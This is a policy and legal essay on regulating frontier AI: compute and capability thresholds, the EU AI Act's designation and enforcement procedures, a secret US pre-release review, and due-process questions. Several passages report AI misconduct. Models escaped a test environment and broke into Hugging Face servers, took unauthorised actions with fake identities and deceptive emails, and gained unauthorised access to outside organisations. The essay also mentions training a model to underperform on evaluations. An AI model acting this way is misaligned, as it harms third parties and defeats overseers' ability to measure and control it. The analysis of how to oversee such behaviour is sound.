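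But nobody can measure a model's capabilities until it exists. *Legal Considerations* concludes that a capability test can govern a model's release but is hard to use for regulating its development. The results also depend on how the test is run. Suppose the law covers any model that finds 50 of 100 flaws planted in a program. A model might find 42 with one attempt at each flaw and 61 with ten. Unless the law specifies the number of attempts, the tools and who runs the test, the two sides could bring correct but conflicting results to court. A developer could also train its model to do badly on the test. Keeping the questions secret makes this harder, but an honest developer then can't predict its own result, as with the classified benchmark in the US federal review.

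An early version of SB 1047 tried to combine capability and compute. It covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with 10²⁶. The second test would have covered newer models that reached that performance with less compute. After objections that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced this test with a requirement that training cost over $100 million, and a model had to meet both the compute and cost thresholds to be covered. The change excluded cheaper models but made the bill more likely to miss dangerous ones.

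OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed another measure, pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. He suggested that laboratories commit to staying within common limits, based on loss and other measurements, until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan supports shared measures but points out that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems. A law based on loss alone would therefore miss much of the improvement that worries security officials.

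### The size of the company

Revenue is easy to look up and changes slowly, but it provides little information about a model. Lawmakers use it mainly to exempt small firms. A California Assembly committee added a $100 million revenue test to SB 53's compute test to avoid burdening startups. Legislators later raised the threshold to $500 million, according to an Assembly analysis.

A revenue test on its own would cover a large retailer with a harmless chatbot and exempt a well-funded laboratory with few customers. Anthropic's alternative test of $1 billion in annual research spending would cover that laboratory. It would still miss a small group that built a dangerous model cheaply, so size tests suit duties that need a large staff better than they suit emergency powers. Companies could avoid a size test by training models through a subsidiary, so SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue.

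*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which an expert group wrote at the governor's request, describes compute as the most attractive of the cost-based thresholds, but one that generally works best combined with other measures.

### How the EU combines the tests

The EU AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Their providers must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act uses compute to decide quickly which models are covered, and then lets either the provider or the regulator dispute the result.

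Article 51 of the EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities". The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models improve. It presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Article 51 also lets the Commission designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent, regardless of how much compute its training used.

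Annex XIII lists what the Commission must consider when it designates a model:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute, or a substitute such as cost or energy use;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images;
- results on benchmarks, including how autonomous and adaptable the model is;
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered businesses there can use it;
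- the number of registered end users.

The annex does not weight its criteria, so a provider can see which facts matter but not how many are enough. A provider whose model was trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations therefore cannot be sure that it is exempt. The same flexibility lets the Commission cover an efficient model that falls below the compute threshold, which a US regulator with only a 10²⁶-operation threshold cannot do.

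The European Commission's *Article 52*, an official online copy of the text, requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold or learning that it will. The company with the 200-billion-parameter model could calculate the compute before training, so its two weeks could start long before the model is finished.

With its notification, the provider may argue that its model's specific characteristics mean that it exceptionally poses no systemic risk. It might show, for example, that an inefficient training run used 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations but produced a model far less capable than the leading ones. The provider has to prove this. If the Commission finds that the arguments are not well enough substantiated, it rejects them and the model remains classified as posing systemic risk. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission to respond.

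The Commission can also designate a model that the provider failed to notify it about. It can also designate models using the criteria in Annex XIII, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

A provider whose model the Commission has designated under Annex XIII can ask for a reassessment after six months and, if that fails, again six months later. Its request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. A provider could point out that newer models have overtaken its own, but it would have to go to court to argue that the Commission misread the original benchmarks. The article gives no express right of reassessment to a provider whose model is in the category because of its compute and whose counter-arguments failed.

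Finally, the Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. Hospitals and banks can use the list to see which of their suppliers have these duties. But Article 52 does not require the Commission to publish its reasons with the list, so the list alone would do little to help other developers predict the next designation.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, seems to have left this procedure unchanged. The European Commission marks the Omnibus's changes in its consolidated text of July 27, 2026, and it marks none in Article 52.

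### Changing the criteria without being arbitrary

A computing threshold failed in the United States because officials couldn't keep up. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon passed the limit, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure became obsolete, and according to *Legal Considerations* the controls were ineffective at best for several years. To fix this, officials would have needed the power to change the unit of measurement as well as the limit.

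Some legal definitions can change what they cover without being amended. The EU's definition, which compares a model with the most advanced ones, is one example, and US chemicals law is another. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of known chemicals, and any substance not on it counts as new and needs clearance. A similar AI law would cover unfamiliar kinds of model and stop covering them as regulators came to understand them. But a developer would have to predict what the regulator will consider unfamiliar, and that might change during training.

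The usual alternative is to let an agency revise the number. In the United States, the agency generally has to publish a proposal, invite comments, respond to them and wait at least 30 days before the new rule takes effect. *Legal Considerations* puts the process at several months to several years, and White House review of major rules typically adds several more months. An agency can skip steps for "good cause", and the Bureau of Industry and Security waived the waiting period for a chip rule in October 2023. Congress could also set a shorter procedure for this one number.

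An agency that could change the threshold overnight could use that power to target one company, for example by lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 9 × 10²⁵ in the week before that company's launch. The statute could make this harder by stating what the threshold is for, such as covering models that could help attack critical infrastructure, and requiring the agency to publish evidence that the old number no longer serves that purpose. It could also fix a date each year for the review, so that the agency could not time a change to a particular launch without declaring an emergency. Finally, it could apply a new threshold only to training runs that start after the threshold is published.

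The last of these limits reflects *FCC v. Fox* (2012), in which the Supreme Court threw out indecency findings against two television networks because the regulator had tightened its policy after the broadcasts and then applied it to them. An AI agency that lowered a threshold and penalised a company for a model it had already released would have the same problem. It could still require new safety work from then on.

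California legislators removed the Attorney General's power to adjust SB 53's definitions by regulation, according to the later California Assembly analysis. The Department of Technology instead recommends changes each year, and only the Legislature can make them. This cautious method protects developers from sudden changes by an official, but Kaplan's disclosure shows that the state can know its threshold misses important models and still have to wait for a new statute.

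### Why the legal form matters

A sensible criterion can still fail in court if the agency had no power to adopt it, or adopted it in the wrong kind of document. In 2010 the US Department of Energy defined a "small electric motor" as one with up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower wasn't small. The court found the statute ambiguous and accepted the department's reading because it was reasonable. After *Loper Bright*, a court would probably decide for itself which reading was better. *Legal Considerations* uses the case to argue that if Congress uses "frontier model" in a statute and leaves the details to an agency, it should expressly authorise the agency to define the term and update the definition.

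A closer parallel is the EU General Court's ruling of September 10, 2025, in cases that Meta and TikTok brought over the Digital Services Act. The law requires the largest online platforms to pay the Commission an annual supervision fee that depends on how many users they have. The Commission set out its method of counting users in the individual decisions that set each company's fee. The court held that the method was an essential part of calculating the fee, so the Commission should have adopted it in a delegated act, a general measure that the European Parliament or the Council can block. It annulled both decisions but kept their effects in place for up to twelve months so that the Commission could adopt the method in the correct form.

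The companies still had to pay, but the ruling gives AI providers an argument to try. Under the AI Act, the Commission must adopt a delegated act to change the 10²⁵ threshold or the factors in Annex XIII, so it cannot add a factor while designating a particular model. The rules for counting operations are more open to challenge. Article 53 allows the Commission to set calculation methods for providers' documentation by delegated act, but it has explained how to count training compute in guidelines, which are not binding.

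The argument is weaker than Meta's and TikTok's, because the Digital Services Act required a delegated act to set the fee method, whereas Article 53 of the AI Act only permits one. But the classification of the 50-billion-parameter model depends entirely on counting synthetic data, which the AI Act mentions only in a recital. The model's provider would have good reason to ask a court whether a recital and non-binding guidelines are enough to support that classification.

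## Secret tests and reviews that are voluntary in name

Companies can read the EU's rules for counting operations, even if they dispute them. But the US federal government uses a classified test to decide which models its review covers, and has shown the review procedure only to selected companies.

### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) on June 2, 2026. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cyber-defence agency 60 days to create a benchmark and a framework.

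The benchmark is a classified set of tests that measure how well AI models can hack. Officials use it to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy from the White House. The wording is unclear about whether the director only sets the threshold or also applies it to each model. The tests cover only hacking, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall below the threshold.

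The framework is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government then choose together which partners get early access.

The 30 days therefore end with the release to partners, which may come well before the public release. If a developer hands over a model on March 1 and wants its partners to test it for two weeks, the partners could have to wait until March 31 and the public until April 14. The order sets no limit on the partner stage.

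Section 3 also provides that it does not authorise a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. That limits what officials can do under this order, but section 5 preserves the powers agencies have under other laws. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those powers when it sent its letter to Anthropic. Section 5 adds that the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so if officials took 45 days over a review, the developer could not rely on the order to hold them to 30.

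Law firms told clients to take the voluntary review seriously. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days.

### The unpublished framework

On August 3, a White House official told reporters that the framework was finished but would not describe it. The official acknowledged that it was unclassified but said "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", as quoted in Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026). The next day, officials went over the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and a few others. Only participating companies would receive the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

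The public knows about the framework through people briefed on those meetings. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it defines a covered model as closed-source, state-of-the-art and a national security risk, without clearly defining the last two terms. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review. During the 30 days the model stays in a high-security environment, the developer logs who uses it, and the developer's own employees have limited access.

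The public order does not mention closed-source models or the possibility that companies might have to restrict their own engineers' use of a new model for a month. That restriction may well be sensible, since a company can misuse or lose control of a model before releasing it. But it is a substantial burden for a company that uses its newest model to write code, and a company that had read only the order and was not in the meetings would have to decide whether to volunteer without knowing about it.

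Excluding open models is odd on safety grounds, because a developer cannot recall published weights. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials told the companies they were considering an extension to open-weight models. The exclusion could also hurt open-source developers, some of whom said in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) that customers might prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

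The government has also not published its criteria for choosing the roughly 100 organisations that, according to De Mooy, had early access in August.

The public has lost its main source of official test results. In June the administration reportedly told CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*. In November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the government's AI testing division had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials had also recently asked the division's staff to report informally to a White House office. The article calls the division CAISSI, apparently a new name for CAISI. The framework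 was still unpublished in early November.

### How far the case for secrecy goes

There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. If the NSA published 200 programs with planted flaws, the answers would soon spread online and into training data, and a model could score well by memorizing them. A developer that wanted to avoid coverage could train its model to fail the tests. Publishing the benchmark might also reveal real flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

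Detailed results can be dangerous too. Attackers who read a report that a certain model can take over a certain make of water-pump controller would know which model to use and which equipment to target. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding sensitive model details and data on cyber threats could become targets.

But these reasons apply to the questions, the answers and the detailed results. They don't explain why the public can't know when the 30 days start or how an organisation gets onto the access list. The leading developers are best placed to cheat on the test, and they are the ones who have seen the framework.

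Testers can also publish much about their results without revealing the test. Nolan reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had announced that Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during hacking evaluations in July. The institute described the behaviour, which included creating fake GitHub identities and sending deceptive emails. In September 2025, CAISI itself published a comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones that included their scores on hacking tasks.

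Protect Democracy points to an even more detailed disclosure. In July, AI models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Within about six weeks, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and two outside groups published their own analysis of about 1,300 agent transcripts. Officials could fairly reply that this incident was over by then, while a flaw in a power grid may take months to repair. That would justify delaying the release of some findings, but not withholding the procedure.

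Secrecy also prevents outside researchers from noticing when one of the benchmark's tasks is broken or much easier than officials believe. The government could let cleared outside experts check the tasks. Before each review, it could also publish a cryptographic hash of the test, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The hash would not reveal the questions, but an inspector could use it later to confirm that every developer had faced the same test.

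### What the government could publish

| Part of the review | Could be public | Could stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| Capability categories | "Finds and exploits unknown flaws in widely used software without human help" | The programs and flaws in the test |
| Standard of proof | The success rate required, the number of attempts and who confirms the result | Scores on individual tasks |
| Deadlines | When the clock starts, how long it can run and the grounds for extending it | The testers' methods |
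| Outcomes | Whether officials cleared or restricted the model, and under what legal power | The technical finding behind a restriction |
| Yearly statistics | How many models officials reviewed, for how long and with what results | Details of unreleased models |

The standard of proof, including the number of attempts, affects how reliable a finding is. Suppose the threshold is success in half of all attempts, and a model's true success rate is 45%. If officials make only 20 independent attempts, the model has a 41% chance of reaching the threshold by luck. With 200 attempts, the chance falls to about 9%. A developer that knew the number of attempts could judge how much to trust a finding without seeing any of the questions.

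The public thresholds in US export controls already work this way. The threshold for the most common type of encryption is a 56-bit key, and a company can look up its own product's key length. For AI chips, the Commerce Department's October 2023 rule set a threshold of 4,800 for "total processing performance", which is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip performs each second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

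312 × 16 = 4,992.

The A100 is therefore above the threshold, and anyone with the data sheet can work this out.

The main drawback of a public threshold is that companies can aim just below it, as the history of chip controls also shows. An earlier rule, from 2022, covered chips that exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800, an A100 limited to 400 gigabytes a second, and sold it in China until the department changed the criteria a year later. An AI developer could do the same with a published capability threshold. If its model is in fact worse at hacking, the threshold has worked as intended. If the model only appears worse in tests, secret questions are a better defence than a secret threshold.

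AI models are harder to classify than chips because their hacking ability isn't listed on a data sheet. De Mooy suggests combining a public screen, based on computing or capability, with classified tests. Developers would know from the screen whether to expect a review, and the tests would decide its result. She also wants consequences if officials fail to report on their reviews, such as a duty to notify an inspector general or Congress, and a public log of any extensions. If the failures continued, the programme would expire unless Congress renewed it.

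### GPT-5.6 and the missing decision

In late June, OpenAI limited its new models to government-vetted partners. It did so at the government's request and without any public order, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), which cites a CNBC report of June 26. The restricted release of GPT-5.6 lasted two weeks. Officials finished the framework more than a month after the request, so OpenAI could not have used it to learn how long the restriction would last or what would end it.

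OpenAI may have agreed willingly. Developers sometimes stage releases on their own initiative, and giving a strong hacking model to defenders first is a reasonable precaution. But two weeks earlier Anthropic had refused a similar request and lost both of its models the same day, and Fable 5 was still offline when OpenAI agreed. De Mooy thinks the laboratories probably calculated that resisting would hurt them more than complying. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), a source says the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

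If the government had ordered the delay, OpenAI could have asked a court to examine the order's legal basis and reasoning. But courts review only final agency action, and the government would argue that a request OpenAI was free to refuse doesn't qualify. The delay would also be over long before a judge could rule.

Suing over the executive order itself would also be difficult, because section 3 instructs only federal officials. In August 2026 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge by several states to directives on postal ballots. It found that the disputed sections required and forbade nothing "of anyone outside the executive branch", according to *SCOTUS tosses one of two injunctions against Trump USPS mail-in ballot rules* (Otto, 2026). The government could make the same argument about the AI review.

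### When a request becomes coercion

The First Amendment offers another route. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent a book distributor lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not ban a book or prosecute anyone, but its notices thanked the distributor in advance for his cooperation and reminded him that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer usually visited afterwards to ask what he had done. He stopped selling the books. The state argued that he had been free to ignore the advice, but the Supreme Court treated the notices as "thinly veiled threats" and held the system unconstitutional. The publishers brought the case, although the commission had pressured the distributor.

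In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, had told the insurer Lloyd's that she would be less interested in pursuing its unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously allowed the case to proceed, holding that officials may try to persuade but may not threaten to use their power against someone to punish or suppress speech. Courts look at the official's words and tone, whether the official has regulatory power, whether the recipient took the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences.

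A developer in OpenAI's position would have strong evidence on some of these points. The Commerce Department had just shown what it could do to a company that refused, even if its legal authority was doubtful. Jeffrey Kessler's remark to Congress about his bureau's "tools" came in July, too late to explain OpenAI's decision, but a developer that received a similar request in August could cite it. The wording and tone of the request would be harder to prove because officials made it in private, so the developer would need emails, notes or a witness.

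Showing that the government was trying to suppress speech would be harder still. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code but let the government take into account what the code does. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's answers count as speech. Officials would argue that they delayed GPT-5.6 because it could hack computers, not because of any opinion it might express. In *Vullo*, by contrast, the regulator had allegedly targeted the NRA for promoting guns.

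A developer would have a better case if officials had pressured it for criticising them. In August 2026 a federal judge ruled that the Defense Department had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in retaliation for such criticism, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*.

Customers who sued would also have to show that the government caused their injuries. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court held that social media users could not sue federal officials over platforms' decisions to remove posts, because the users had not shown that the officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, were responsible. A hospital that got GPT-5.6 two weeks late would have to show that OpenAI would otherwise have released it to everyone at once.

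Even a developer with good evidence might not sue, since it will need the same officials' cooperation for its next model. Congress could reduce dependence on the courts by requiring officials to put any request to delay or limit a release in writing. The request would state whether the developer was free to refuse and, if not, which law required it to comply. This would be less convenient than a phone call, but in an emergency officials could call first and send the document the next day.

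### The lawsuit for the framework

On August 7, 2026, Protect Democracy filed Freedom of Information Act requests for records about the review with the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. It sued all four on September 1 in the federal district court in Washington. It sought the framework's text, the names of the participating companies and the government's legal authority for the review, and similar records about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software flaws also created by the order. It did not ask for the classified benchmark or its thresholds. It asked the court to order release of the requested records by September 30, arguing that each new model would otherwise go through the review before anyone outside could examine the rules.

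The White House science office soon released 132 pages, but officials had blacked out almost everything on them (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The two sides then reached an agreement, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories. On October 30 the government replied that it had found 30 relevant records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none of them.

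Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's index of the 30 withheld records. One is the framework, a seven-page document dated July 31. Another is a draft executive order from May, which the government cited as the record on its legal authority. The other 28 are emails to AI laboratories, and one Commerce Department letter, identifying partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The earliest dates from June 25, so officials were clearing partners about five weeks before they finished the framework. These messages suggest that the voluntary review produces written decisions, at least about who gets access.

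The government relies on several exemptions, including one for national security. That exemption covers only properly classified records, but the official said in August that the framework was unclassified. The official may have been wrong, or someone may have classified the document later. A 2009 executive order allowed officials to classify a record even after someone had requested it, if a senior official took part. The national-security exemption may be Protect Democracy's most difficult obstacle, because judges usually defer to the government on whether releasing a record would damage national security.

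The other grounds for withholding the framework look weaker. The government cites the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects threat information shared between companies and the government. A review procedure doesn't obviously fit that description. The government also cites the exemption for internal deliberations and presidential communications. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck* (1975), the Supreme Court held that an agency cannot use the deliberations privilege to hide the policies it applies. The presidential communications privilege can cover finished documents, but in 2013 a federal judge in Washington ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid because officials had distributed it widely within the government. The AI framework has gone beyond the government to private companies.

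The government has a better argument for withholding the partner list, which it says comes from companies' confidential customer lists. It could still publish the criteria for joining the list without naming any customer.

In early November, Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these exemptions. Protect Democracy has moved faster than most requesters. Even a simple request to the Department of Education took 171 days on average, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*. If Protect Democracy wins, developers and their customers will be able to read the rules, but a company that objects to a delay will still need a decision it can challenge.

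## Notice, evidence and reply before a decision

Before restricting a model, an agency can tell the developer what it proposes and why, and wait for a reply. This delays the decision, but developers often have information that officials lack. With a few days' notice in June, for example, Anthropic could have shown officials that other companies' models found the same flaws as Fable 5.

### What the developer needs in order to answer

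A useful notice states the exact model version, the legal power the agency would use, the published criterion it thinks the model meets, the proposed restriction and the deadline for a reply. The agency should send its evidence with the notice. For example, if the criterion covers models that can take over a company's network without human help, the agency might report that testers bypassed the model's safeguards and that the model then took over a simulated network in 12 of 20 attempts. It might propose limiting the model to vetted customers. The developer could reply that the simulated network lacked ordinary defences, or that the developer has since blocked the testers' technique. A developer could not answer a claim as vague as the unexplained "national security threat" that Anthropic reportedly heard about in June.

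A chance to reply is valuable even when nobody disputes the facts. In *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), a school board dismissed a security guard who had not disclosed a felony conviction, which he said he had thought was a misdemeanour. The Supreme Court held that he should have had a chance to respond before he lost his job, partly because the board could have chosen a milder penalty and was most likely to listen before it had acted. The same reasoning would help a developer that admits its safeguards failed and objects only to the remedy.

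The person who decides a case should not have investigated it, because people who spend weeks collecting evidence of a danger tend to believe in it. US law guarantees this separation only in some formal hearings. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), a Wisconsin medical board investigated a doctor and then planned to decide whether to suspend his licence. The Supreme Court held that combining the two roles does not by itself violate the Constitution. Congress would therefore have to write the separation into an AI statute. Few officials can judge a hacking evaluation, and most of those who can may already work on the testing team, so the separate decision-maker would need their own technical adviser.

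Finally, the agency should give written reasons that apply the published criterion and answer the developer's main objections. The reasons should be specific enough for the developer to know what to fix and for a court to review the decision. For example, the agency could write "The patch blocks the original prompt, but testers got round it with two rewordings in a day" instead of "The model poses an unacceptable risk", which could describe any model. The agency should also explain why a milder restriction would not be enough.

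### How much procedure the US Constitution requires

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take anyone's liberty or property "without due process of law". Courts decide how much process is due with a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after telling him its tentative conclusion and letting him answer in writing. He argued that he should have had a full hearing first. The Supreme Court weighed three things:

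- the private interest at stake;
- the risk that the existing procedure would produce a mistake, and how much extra procedure would reduce that risk;
- the government's interest, including the cost and delay of extra procedure.

The Court ruled against Eldridge because he could have a full hearing later and recover his missed payments, and because it thought doctors' reports were reliable enough to assess on paper. Even in this case, which people often cite as a reason to give less procedure, Eldridge had received written notice, a summary of the evidence, access to his file and time to reply, which is more than Anthropic received in June.

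A developer must first show that the government is taking something the Constitution protects. A company that already sells access to a model can cite its contracts, trade secrets and servers. It has a weaker claim over a model it has not released. The government could also argue that sales to foreign customers are not protected, because the Supreme Court said in 1933 that nobody has a vested right to trade with other countries.

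If the developer passes that stage, its interest in a deployed model is large. Customers may leave within days, and unlike Eldridge, the company could probably not recover its losses, since the US government is generally immune from claims for lost profits. The risk of error is also higher than with a routine medical report, because testers are still working out how to measure what a model can do. A written reply would reduce that risk with little delay or expense. A trial with witnesses would take much longer and might add little, unless the two sides disagree about what the testers did.

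The government's interest depends on how much damage the model could do during the notice period. Judge Richard Posner applied the *Mathews* test as a rough calculation in *Sutton v. City of Milwaukee* (1982), a case about towing illegally parked cars. He compared the losses that advance notice would prevent with the burden it would place on the city, and concluded that the city could tow first because requiring notice would defeat the purpose of towing.

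The same arithmetic works for a model. Suppose a restriction would cost the developer and its customers $600 million, and 20% of such restrictions are mistakes. If a week for reply reduces the error rate to 8%, it saves an expected

(0.20 − 0.08) × $600 million = $72 million.

In the other 80% of cases the model is dangerous, and waiting gives attackers another week to use it. If they would do harm *H* in that week, the expected harm from waiting is 0.8 × *H*. Waiting is worthwhile if *H* is less than $90 million.

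These figures are invented, and an agency would have only a rough idea of *H*. But it can often reduce *H* without withdrawing the model, for example by asking the developer to block hacking-related requests for the week. It should also keep the notice confidential so that attackers don't learn of the weakness. One case does resemble the parked cars, because a developer that learns of a coming ban on publishing its model's weights could publish them first. The agency would need to freeze publication while it waits for the reply.

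### Disputes over test results

A test score means little without the details of the test. To check a finding, a developer needs to know:

- which version of the model the testers used, and which safeguards were running;
- what instructions, tools and human help the model had;
- how many attempts it made, and how much time and computing each one used;
- how the testers decided that an attempt had succeeded;
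- what the model actually did, as recorded in the transcripts.

The transcripts matter because testers often use another AI system to grade the results. Suppose a model makes 400 attempts to break into a system, and the grader marks 30 as successful. The developer reads the transcripts and finds that the grader catches every real success but also passes 5% of the failures. If *x* is the number of real successes, then

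*x* + 0.05 × (400 − *x*) = 30,

so *x* is about 11. The model's true success rate is under 3%, and the agency had reported 7.5%.

The developer may also accept the score and dispute its significance, as Anthropic did in June. Whether a model helps attackers depends partly on what they can already do with other models. An agency that thinks a bypass is dangerous should therefore run the same tasks on a few widely available models and include the scores in the notice.

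Developers should be able to repeat the test. If the developer and the agency get different results, an independent evaluator can run it again with both watching. To guard against cheating, the agency can require the developer to preserve the model version the testers used, and supervise the repeat on that version. If the questions must stay secret, the agency can supply new tasks of similar difficulty and show transcripts from a few old tasks it no longer plans to use.

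The decision should also record how uncertain the result is. Twelve successes in 20 attempts is a rate of 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 39% to 78%. That interval doesn't account for other possible errors, such as a simulated network that was easier to attack than a real one, or a prompt the testers missed that would have made the model more dangerous. A regime could accept weaker evidence for a two-week limit on risky uses than for an indefinite withdrawal, as long as its published criteria explain the difference.

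### The EU procedure

Under the EU AI Act's procedure for investigating general-purpose models, the European Commission can move from questions to tests, and then to restrictions and fines. The Commission's AI Office carries out much of this procedure.

| Provision | What the Commission can do | What the provider gets |
|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | Request documents and information | A statement of the legal basis, purpose, deadline and possible fines |
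| Article 92 | Test the model, or appoint independent experts to do so | The reasons for requesting access, and a chance to object to an expert |
| Article 93 | Request compliance or safety measures, or that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Usually at least 10 working days to reply |
| Article 101 | Impose a fine | Preliminary findings, at least 21 days to reply, and access to the file |

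The Commission can test a model to check whether it complies, if the provider's documents aren't enough to tell, or to investigate a systemic risk. It may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before requesting information, access or a safety measure, but the provider has no right to one. If the provider offers safety commitments during a dialogue about measures, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

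Article 93 lets the Commission "request" a withdrawal, but a provider that refuses risks a fine. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 93 lets the Commission request measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", but oddly sets no such condition for withdrawal. The Commission would still have to show that withdrawal was necessary and appropriate.

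Article 94 gives the provider a right to reply to a proposed withdrawal by applying the rules that protect sellers of ordinary products. The Commission must state its exact grounds, explain how to appeal and allow at least 10 working days for a reply. In urgent cases it can act first, but must then hear the provider as soon as possible and review the measure promptly.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets detailed rules on tests and fines. It entered into force on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. When the Commission proposes a fine, the provider has at least 21 days to respond in writing and can ask for more time before the deadline passes. The response can be up to 50 pages long, plus annexes of evidence. The regulation does not provide for an oral hearing, where a provider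 could question the people who tested its model. In EU antitrust cases, companies can ask for a hearing, which is run by a hearing officer who is independent of the investigating team.

The provider can see the Commission's file only after it receives the preliminary findings. It then gets every document the findings mention, with business secrets blacked out. Normally, only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see the rest of the file. They see it without redactions but may not tell the provider what is in it. For example, if the Commission compared the provider's model with a rival's, the provider's outside expert might be able to read the rival's full results but could not ask the provider's engineers whether those results look right.

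This arrangement could cause particular trouble with test evidence. The Commission can demand model weights and the same access that the provider's employees have, and can require the provider to switch off its logs. Switching off the logs stops the provider from learning the test questions, but also leaves it without its own record of the tests. The right of access doesn't cover the Commission's internal documents, and the regulation has no rule on whether test transcripts count as internal. The Commission could settle this by attaching the transcripts to its findings.

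The rules on experts are firmer. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert had with the provider or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. The provider can raise concerns about an expert's suitability, but the Commission may dismiss the expert on that basis only if the provider's evidence is "manifestly and unequivocally" convincing.

The 21-day period and the detailed rules on file access apply to fines. A provider facing a withdrawal has only the shorter right of reply and the general right under the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights to see its file. Yet losing the European market could easily cost more than 3% of turnover. It would make sense to extend the same file access to withdrawals whenever the Commission has time to wait for a reply.

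### First uses of the EU powers

The Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent its first formal questions on August 24 in letters titled "Simple request for information". Companies with systemic-risk models received extra questions. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* also reported that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright. If a company ignores such a request, the Commission can send another, and the company then risks a fine.

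OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, and over the summer an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but it reportedly found them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google disclosed a similar incident in September, but the reports on the October requests name only OpenAI and Anthropic.

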